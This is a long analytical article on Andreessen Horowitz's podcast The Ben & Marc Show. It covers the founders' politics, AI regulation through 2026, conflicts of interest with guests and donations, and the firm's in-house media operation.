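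Lopatto also judged the founders by their own standard, what is good for startups, and this criticism is more damaging. Silicon Valley depends on foreign engineers, many of whom work on H-1B visas. The government refused about 13 percent of H-1B applications in fiscal 2017, almost 25 percent in fiscal 2018, under Trump, and 2 percent in 2022. A voter who cared only about startups would have to weigh this against the tax and the SEC. Yet the hosts used the word "immigration" only when describing the chart that Trump had turned to look at as the bullet passed him. Lopatto asked Wennmachers why they had left the subject out and got no reply.

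She found another contradiction in Andreessen's views on competition. He complained that the largest companies were too powerful, but also that regulators were stopping them from buying startups. He sat on Meta's board, and a16z had invested in OpenAI. Both complaints make sense for an investor, since selling to a large company is a common way for a startup to repay its backers. But such sales do not make Big Tech smaller, and here the interests of startups' investors differ from the public's interest in competition.

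The founders' later actions and statements are also hard to explain by a single issue. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that Horowitz and his wife planned a "significant" donation to Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. Horowitz told his staff that the donation was personal and that Harris had been a great friend to the couple. After the election, Andreessen, who gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, described a much broader change of mind in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said he had spent six years rebuilding his view of the world after Trump's first victory, and that Silicon Valley had led a "soft authoritarian social revolution". The tax proposal may have been the deciding factor, as he said in July, but his views had been changing for years.

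### The same argument in 2026

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he repealed Biden's AI order. In June 2026 his administration made Anthropic temporarily switch off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of security fears. It also had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Masnick compared these events with the July 2024 episode. Biden's government had wanted reports about powerful models, while Trump's was deciding who could use them, which was much closer to what the founders had said they feared.

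Masnick found no public sign that either man regretted his choice. Shortly before the limits, Andreessen was telling podcast audiences he was glad that Biden's "ruinous" attacks on AI were over and unlikely to return, according to Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*. On July 16, 2026, exactly two years after the endorsement, a16z reposted, as *Replay 2025*, a 2025 conversation between the founders and Sacks about the administration's approach to AI.

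Masnick concluded that policy had never mattered to them and that they wanted access to power. His best evidence was a remark by the investor Jason Calacanis, who told an interviewer that Silicon Valley had turned on Biden because he "didn't return their calls". The time the hosts spent discussing their failed requests for meetings supports this. But Calacanis was talking about Silicon Valley in general, and the founders did get much of the policy they had asked for. Trump's victory ended the proposal to tax unrealized gains, and in February 2025 the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, one of a16z's best-known investments.

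The founders could also defend the 2026 limits by quoting Horowitz. He said in the episode that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them", and compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that nobody could control. By 2026 Mythos was finding serious flaws in widely used software faster than Microsoft could fix them. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's original AI policy, thought the models had become good enough for some of the old fears to come true.

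This would justify some regulation, but not the way the administration went about it. In the same Techdirt article, Masnick quotes Ball's complaint that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Andreessen and Horowitz had made almost the same complaint about Gensler's SEC. The government later drew up a framework under which companies could submit models up to 30 days before release, but it kept the testing criteria secret, so smaller AI companies had to guess what they were. The framework reportedly exempted open models, which anyone can download and run. The founders might count that as a success for the decentralized AI they had argued for in April 2024.

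### The autumn episodes

The show published no episodes for three months after the endorsement. It returned on October 22, 2024, with an episode about Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot that posted on X under the supervision of its creator, Andy Ayrey. Andreessen had given it a $50,000 bitcoin grant that summer. In October a stranger created a joke cryptocurrency based on the bot's posts, the bot promoted it, and the bot's holdings rose to more than a million dollars. A week after the Truth Terminal episode, in "AI, Robotics & the New Global Arms Race", the founders discussed robots and competition with China, which had also been part of their case for Trump. Trump had told them over dinner that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win.

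On November 5, election day, Andreessen and Horowitz released *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*. The episode followed their joint statement on AI policy with Satya Nadella and Brad Smith, Microsoft's two most senior executives. The episode notes mention disputes over censorship among people who work on AI safety and the difficulty of regulating powerful companies while leaving startups free, and end with a call to "find common ground". Seven months earlier, the hosts had warned that Big Tech's political interests ran against technological progress, and Microsoft is one of the largest technology companies. The two sides could agree on particular rules without agreeing about competition, but the alliance makes "Little Tech" look more like a negotiating position than a fixed division between large and small companies.

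The last of these episodes, *Trump is About to Change Everything For Tech Startups*, came out a week after Trump won. Andreessen and Horowitz discussed what his victory would mean for AI, crypto and defense companies, the importance of bipartisan support, and the proper role of regulation. By early December, according to The Free Press, Andreessen had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home.

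## Guests, a moderator and the New Media team, November 2024 to 2026

Six days after the post-election episode, Andreessen and Horowitz released a conversation with Sheriff Kevin McMahill and Chief Mike Gennaro of the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department. Only two of the previous twenty-one episodes had included guests.

### The Las Vegas police

Gennaro said on the show that drones gave his officers accurate information about an incident in under 30 seconds, according to *Las Vegas Metro PD is on a mission* on Police1, a news site for police officers. Flock Safety's license plate readers let officers look for a suspect's car instead of stopping drivers at random, and Prepared911's software let them listen to emergency calls live. McMahill said the department solved 94 percent of its homicides, largely because residents trusted officers enough to tell them who was responsible.

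Horowitz, who lives in Las Vegas, had paid for much of this equipment. In *Safety First*, Horowitz (2024) listed gifts from him and his wife Felicia that add up to about $7.6 million. They spent $800,000 on computer terminals and $120,000 on a gym, an ice machine and a cappuccino machine for the 911 operators. The remaining $6.7 million, nearly nine-tenths of the total, went toward products from Prepared911, Flock Safety and the drone maker Skydio, all a16z portfolio companies.

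Horowitz published these figures because he had heard that reporters were looking into the gifts. Their investigation, TechCrunch's *Ben Horowitz’s cozy relationship with the Las Vegas Police Department* (2024), came out ten days before the episode. According to DroneXL's (2024) summary of the main finding, Skydio sent a proposal in 2023 to Gennaro, then the department's chief of staff, who forwarded it to Horowitz. When Horowitz asked about deployment, Gennaro replied, "Whatever you want, Ben." Robert Vargas, a University of Chicago professor who studies policing, asked in the Las Vegas Review-Journal whether the police were accountable to the public or to their donors.

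In the episode, Horowitz defended the donations as investments that save lives. It is unclear whether listeners also learned that a16z owned stakes in the suppliers. Police1 explains the stakes in its own words and quotes neither host on them. The episode description for *Las Vegas is Becoming the SAFEST City in America* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) praises drones and plate readers but doesn't mention the gifts or the stakes. Horowitz had disclosed both on the firm's website five weeks earlier, but few podcast listeners would have known to look there.

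Horowitz also credited the technology with "spectacular" early results, saying that homicides had fallen from 101 to 80 in a year and shootings from 668 to 525. Murders fell sharply across the United States in 2024, so only part of the drop, if any, can be due to the equipment. His figures on emergency calls are more persuasive. The share that operators answered within 15 seconds rose from 66 to 95 percent, which no national trend would account for.

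### A moderator and more guests

The feed then had no new episodes for five months. On April 21, 2025, *Introducing Erik Torenberg* (Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025) announced that a16z had bought Turpentine, Torenberg's network of technology podcasts, and made him a general partner. Andreessen wrote that the two had talked nearly every day since 2019, mostly in the private group chats where much of Silicon Valley's political conversation had moved. Torenberg had been thinking of starting his own firm. In *Joining a16z*, he wrote that Andreessen told him to "do it all here, but bigger".

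Torenberg moderated the show for the first time eight days later, in an episode on how the founders had built the firm (Horowitz, Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025, *How Andreessen Horowitz Disrupted VC & What's Coming Next*). He took part in at least eight of the nine episodes from then on. The founders recorded the second of the nine in May, in front of a16z's own investors in Las Vegas. a16z also published what appears to be the same talk under another title, and in it the founders explained why Andreessen personally screens people's social media profiles before they join the firm.

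Andreessen and Horowitz released five episodes in 2023, seventeen in 2024, eight in 2025 and one in January 2026. Nineteen of the twenty-two episodes from 2023 and 2024 had no guest, including the long episode on Hollywood, for which The Ben & Marc Show lists only the hosts. Six of the next nine had at least one guest besides Torenberg.

| Group | Guest | Date on the feed | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
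| a16z | Vijay Pande | Dec 2023 | Health and biotechnology investor |
| a16z | Chris Dixon | Feb 2024 | Head of the crypto funds |
| a16z | Anjney Midha | May 2025 | General partner |
| a16z | David Ulevitch and Katherine Boyle | Nov 2025 | Defense and industry investors |
| a16z | Margit Wennmachers | Nov 2025 | Former head of communications |
| Portfolio company | Adam Neumann | Jun 2025 | Founder of Flow (apartments) |
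| Portfolio company | Brian Schimpf | Sep 2025 | Co-founder of Anduril (weapons) |
| Portfolio company | Chris Power | Sep 2025 | Founder of Hadrian (factories) |
| Other | Tony Robbins | Dec 2023 | Motivational speaker |
| Other | Mike Gennaro and Kevin McMahill | Nov 2024 | Las Vegas police |
| Other | Rick Rubin | May 2025 | Music producer |
| Other | Packy McCormick | Jan 2026 | Writer of the newsletter Not Boring |

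Wennmachers is a borderline case, since she had become partner emeritus in July 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Andreessen Horowitz*. Even without her, eight of the fourteen guests worked for a16z or ran a company it had invested in. Gennaro and McMahill used products from a16z's portfolio companies, and the notes to McCormick's episode recommend an article he had written about the firm. The notes to the November episode on defense begin with a sentence about Palmer Luckey, Anduril's best-known founder, but a16z does not list him among the speakers.

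### Rubin, Neumann and the weapons makers

The Rubin episode had the least to do with the firm's business. Rubin had become an internet joke about "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI in ordinary language and letting it write the code. He responded with *The Way of Code*, a version of the Tao Te Ching for programmers. On the show he discussed remixing, AI as another artistic tool, and the acoustic recordings he had produced for Johnny Cash. In the episode's title, vibe coding is "the punk rock of software", presumably because punk also let untrained people take part. Both a16z and Torenberg had invested in Replit, which sells a vibe-coding tool, but the notes do not include this.

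Neumann had built the office company WeWork and lost control of it in 2019, after its attempt to go public collapsed. His new company, Flow, owns and runs apartment buildings, and a16z had invested about $350 million in it in 2022. Andreessen and Horowitz call his return "one of the most unlikely comeback stories in tech". They discussed his childhood, loneliness as a design problem, and Flow's expansion into Saudi Arabia. The chapter "Lessons from WeWork" takes up about two minutes of the hour-and-a-half episode, although other chapters cover how he recovered from the collapse.

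The notes link to Andreessen's blog post about Flow but omit that a16z owns part of the company. An early chapter is called "Meeting and Partnership Formation", so the speakers were probably more open about the relationship in the conversation. Still, "comeback" was generous for a company whose value depended largely on what investors like a16z would pay.

Schimpf and Power came on in September 2025 to explain why the United States is better at designing weapons than at mass-producing them. In war games, the country runs out of munitions in a week, according to the notes. They criticized the military's preference for "exquisite" systems, which are so advanced and expensive that few get made. They proposed automating factories with software and financing them the way investors finance data centers. Anduril sells weapons it can mass-produce, and Hadrian builds automated factories, so both men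 would profit if the government took their advice.

The guests could be right even though they have something to sell, and people who run such factories know things that a defense analyst may not. But a listener would want to know that the hosts would profit too. The notes name the guests' companies but not a16z's stakes in them. Torenberg, the moderator, had also invested in Hadrian before joining the firm. The legal notice under that episode says only that the speakers' views are their own and links to a page of disclosures. By November the notice said that a16z "may maintain investments in the companies discussed", which is better but still doesn't tell listeners which ones.

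### The New Media team

Torenberg's larger job was to build a media department. Alex Danco left the online shopping company Shopify in August 2025 to become the department's editor at large, as he announced in *I'm joining a16z* (Danco, 2025). In November, *What is New Media?* (Torenberg, Danco and colleagues, 2025) described the team as "a few months old", though it was already putting out the firm's main podcast and its newsletter five times a week each. The firm had always published to promote itself, including through earlier efforts such as Future. The main change, reflected in the team's slogan and the title of a16z's *Go-Direct as a Service*, was that it now offered the same service to its portfolio companies.

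In a post marking the team's first year, in June 2026, a16z divided the work into four activities:

- **Creative work.** The team makes launch videos and helps founders write essays. For World Labs, the AI company of the researcher Fei-Fei Li, it filmed an announcement on a stage whose LED walls displayed scenes that the company's own product was generating.
- **Owned channels.** These include an X account with a million followers, a daily newsletter with a quarter of a million subscribers, the podcasts, and a growing Instagram account.
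- **Service to founders.** A dedicated group plans each launch and coordinates the video, the writing and the press coverage. It still pitches stories to journalists.
- **A network of people.** The team runs events, group chats and fellowships, partly to find staff for portfolio companies.

Torenberg told a16z's staff that about 2,000 people had applied for the first New Media Fellowship and that the team had chosen 65. He had also persuaded an eighteen-year-old video maker to join straight from high school.

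Torenberg and his colleagues argued for daily publishing partly on numerical grounds. They wrote that someone who publishes weekly and improves by 1 percent each time is about 65 percent better after a year, while someone who publishes daily and improves by a fifth as much each time is 165 percent better. But a gain of 0.2 percent on each of 260 working days compounds to about 68 percent, roughly the same as the weekly schedule. (They wrote ".02%", which would compound to about 5 percent.) Daily publishing may still be worthwhile for their other reason, that it creates a habit in the audience. The Ben & Marc Show released only eight episodes in 2025, so it did not fit this plan well.

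### Being interesting

In the July 2025 episode *New Media*, Horowitz, Andreessen and Torenberg (2025) explained the thinking behind these changes. They argued that authenticity now works better than polish and that podcasters, rather than pundits, decide what people talk about. They dated the break between technology companies and the press to 2017. One of them attributed Donald Trump's success with the media to his training in reality television, where the job is to create drama.

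The founders spoke more frankly in February 2026, at a staff meeting that a16z (2026) later released as an episode of The a16z Show. Horowitz again brought up the newspaper story about the firm's returns. He couldn't remember whether the Times or the Journal had published it, but he was "pretty sure" that partner Balaji Srinivasan had quit because he thought the story had finished the firm. Horowitz said that about eight outlets mattered then, and nobody could undo what they printed. Now, he said, he and Andreessen could go on thirty podcasts, talk about something more interesting, and "erase that from everybody's memory very quickly".

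He said each of those podcasts would have a much bigger audience than the newspapers. That is an exaggeration, since the New York Times has more than ten million subscribers and very few podcasts reach as many people. More importantly, the firm had answered the 2016 story with a long blog post, while Horowitz's proposed use of the podcast audience doesn't require answering a story at all.

Andreessen argued that companies had spoken through brands and logos because scarce airtime and newspaper columns forced them to keep their messages short and inoffensive. He had sat on the board of a company whose chief executive was delighted whenever he left a stage having said nothing. With unlimited channels, Andreessen argued, the people who make decisions can explain them themselves. Horowitz added that this favors founders, who need an original idea to start a company, over professional managers,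 whom boards tend to choose for having nothing wrong with them. He also said that interesting and powerful people will make enemies, which he considered a good sign.

Most corporate statements are useless, and listeners learn more about a company from an hour with its founder. Andreessen's own experience also supported the case for long podcasts, because he said only his tweets had got him into serious trouble. Horowitz had advised him to say whatever he thought, but to say it on a podcast, where he would have ninety minutes to explain it.

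The firm also cuts short clips from the ninety minutes of conversation. Its standard format is "one hour podcast, one minute clip", described in the July episode as a barbell because it favors very short and very long pieces over anything in between. The long conversation supplies context, which the team removes to make a clip that will spread. Andreessen says a viral post peaks within about twelve hours and is forgotten after thirty-six, so most people who see a clip will never get to the full episode. A clip of his remarks about Biden's officials resurfaced in 2026, and it was no easier to check than a tweet.

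Andreessen, Horowitz and colleagues recorded *The New Rules of Media* (2026) at a summit the team held in June. They returned to the same themes and advised founders on how to develop a public voice.

### Who asks the questions

Newcomer had objected in 2021 that Future let Andreessen publish his message without facing questions. An independent moderator might have asked those questions on the podcast, but Torenberg is a partner in the hosts' firm, runs its marketing and had invested alongside it. He can ask a founder to explain something more clearly, but it would be awkward for him to ask whether a police department should buy drones with money from the drone maker's investor.

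The team addressed a version of the objection in its anniversary post. It quoted an essay that predicted outsiders would call this kind of media "an echo chamber or bubble" and held that the audience came for closeness to insiders. The team replied that technology keeps growing, so there is room for more and more founders to become well known, and that a firm with its own channels can share them freely "because no one can tell us no". The team thereby answered the complaint that the group is too small, but not the complaint that nobody in it has to answer a hostile question.

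Horowitz gave a stronger reply at the February meeting, saying that people used to lose their jobs when reporters misunderstood their remarks, with no way to correct the record. That did happen, and a long recording protects against it. But it would also do so if an outsider asked the questions.

Andreessen also told the staff that newspapers and television would follow viral posts for as long as they existed. The Las Vegas story is a good counterexample. Reporters obtained emails that nobody had posted, and Horowitz released his list of donations first, on his own channels, because he knew they were working on the story.

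The firm's newer programs are somewhat more open to opposing views. Theo Jaffee and Sofia Puccini have interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on the dangers of AI influenced many of the people Andreessen attacked in his manifesto. But Bostrom did not appear opposite Andreessen, and another interview by Jaffee and Puccini is titled "AI Safety Language Is Destroying the Debate".

### Where the show stands

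The last episode on the founders' feed, from January 15, 2026, is the one with McCormick about the media, AI and the firm's new fund. The conversation also ran the same day on The a16z Show as a16z's *Ben & Marc* (2026), subtitled "Why Everything Is About to Get 10x Bigger". The firm's episode list dates the McCormick episode to January 2025, three months before Torenberg joined.

The feed had no newer episodes as of May 2026, nor did the list as of June. No announcement of an end has turned up, and the show had resumed after earlier gaps of three and five months, so it may only be dormant. The founders have kept recording conversations elsewhere. Their 2025 conversation with David Sacks, which Horowitz and colleagues later replayed, was never on the feed. The February and June 2026 conversations went out on The a16z Show. It later released Horowitz and Torenberg's interview with Andy Jassy,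 the head of Amazon, and both founders' discussion with Dixon about what they want to fund.

In April 2026 the firm also launched Monitoring the Situation, an "always-on" media network on X. Andreessen discussed it with Torenberg and Jaffee in a16z's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), mostly by relating it to "the current thing", his term for the subject that everyone online must have an opinion about until another replaces it. A continuous broadcast suits that cycle much better than an occasional ninety-minute podcast.

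Nobody outside the firm knows how many people listened to *The Ben & Marc Show*. In May 2026 it had 132 ratings on Apple Podcasts, averaging 4.2 out of 5. That is few for such famous hosts, though most listeners never rate anything. a16z's video of the July 2025 conversation, *Marc & Ben on the Collapse of Traditional Media* (2025), had about 23,500 YouTube views according to the summary site Glasp, which may have recorded the count early. Neither figure would include viewers of the clips.

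The firm reports a million downloads a month for "the podcast", which most likely means The a16z Show. At five episodes a week, that is roughly 45,000 downloads per new episode, or fewer if people also download old ones. Horowitz might not mind a small audience, since he told the staff that the firm's audience was "founders, not the world" and that he would rather reach 90 percent of founders than 4 percent of everybody. The firm has not published how many founders listen.
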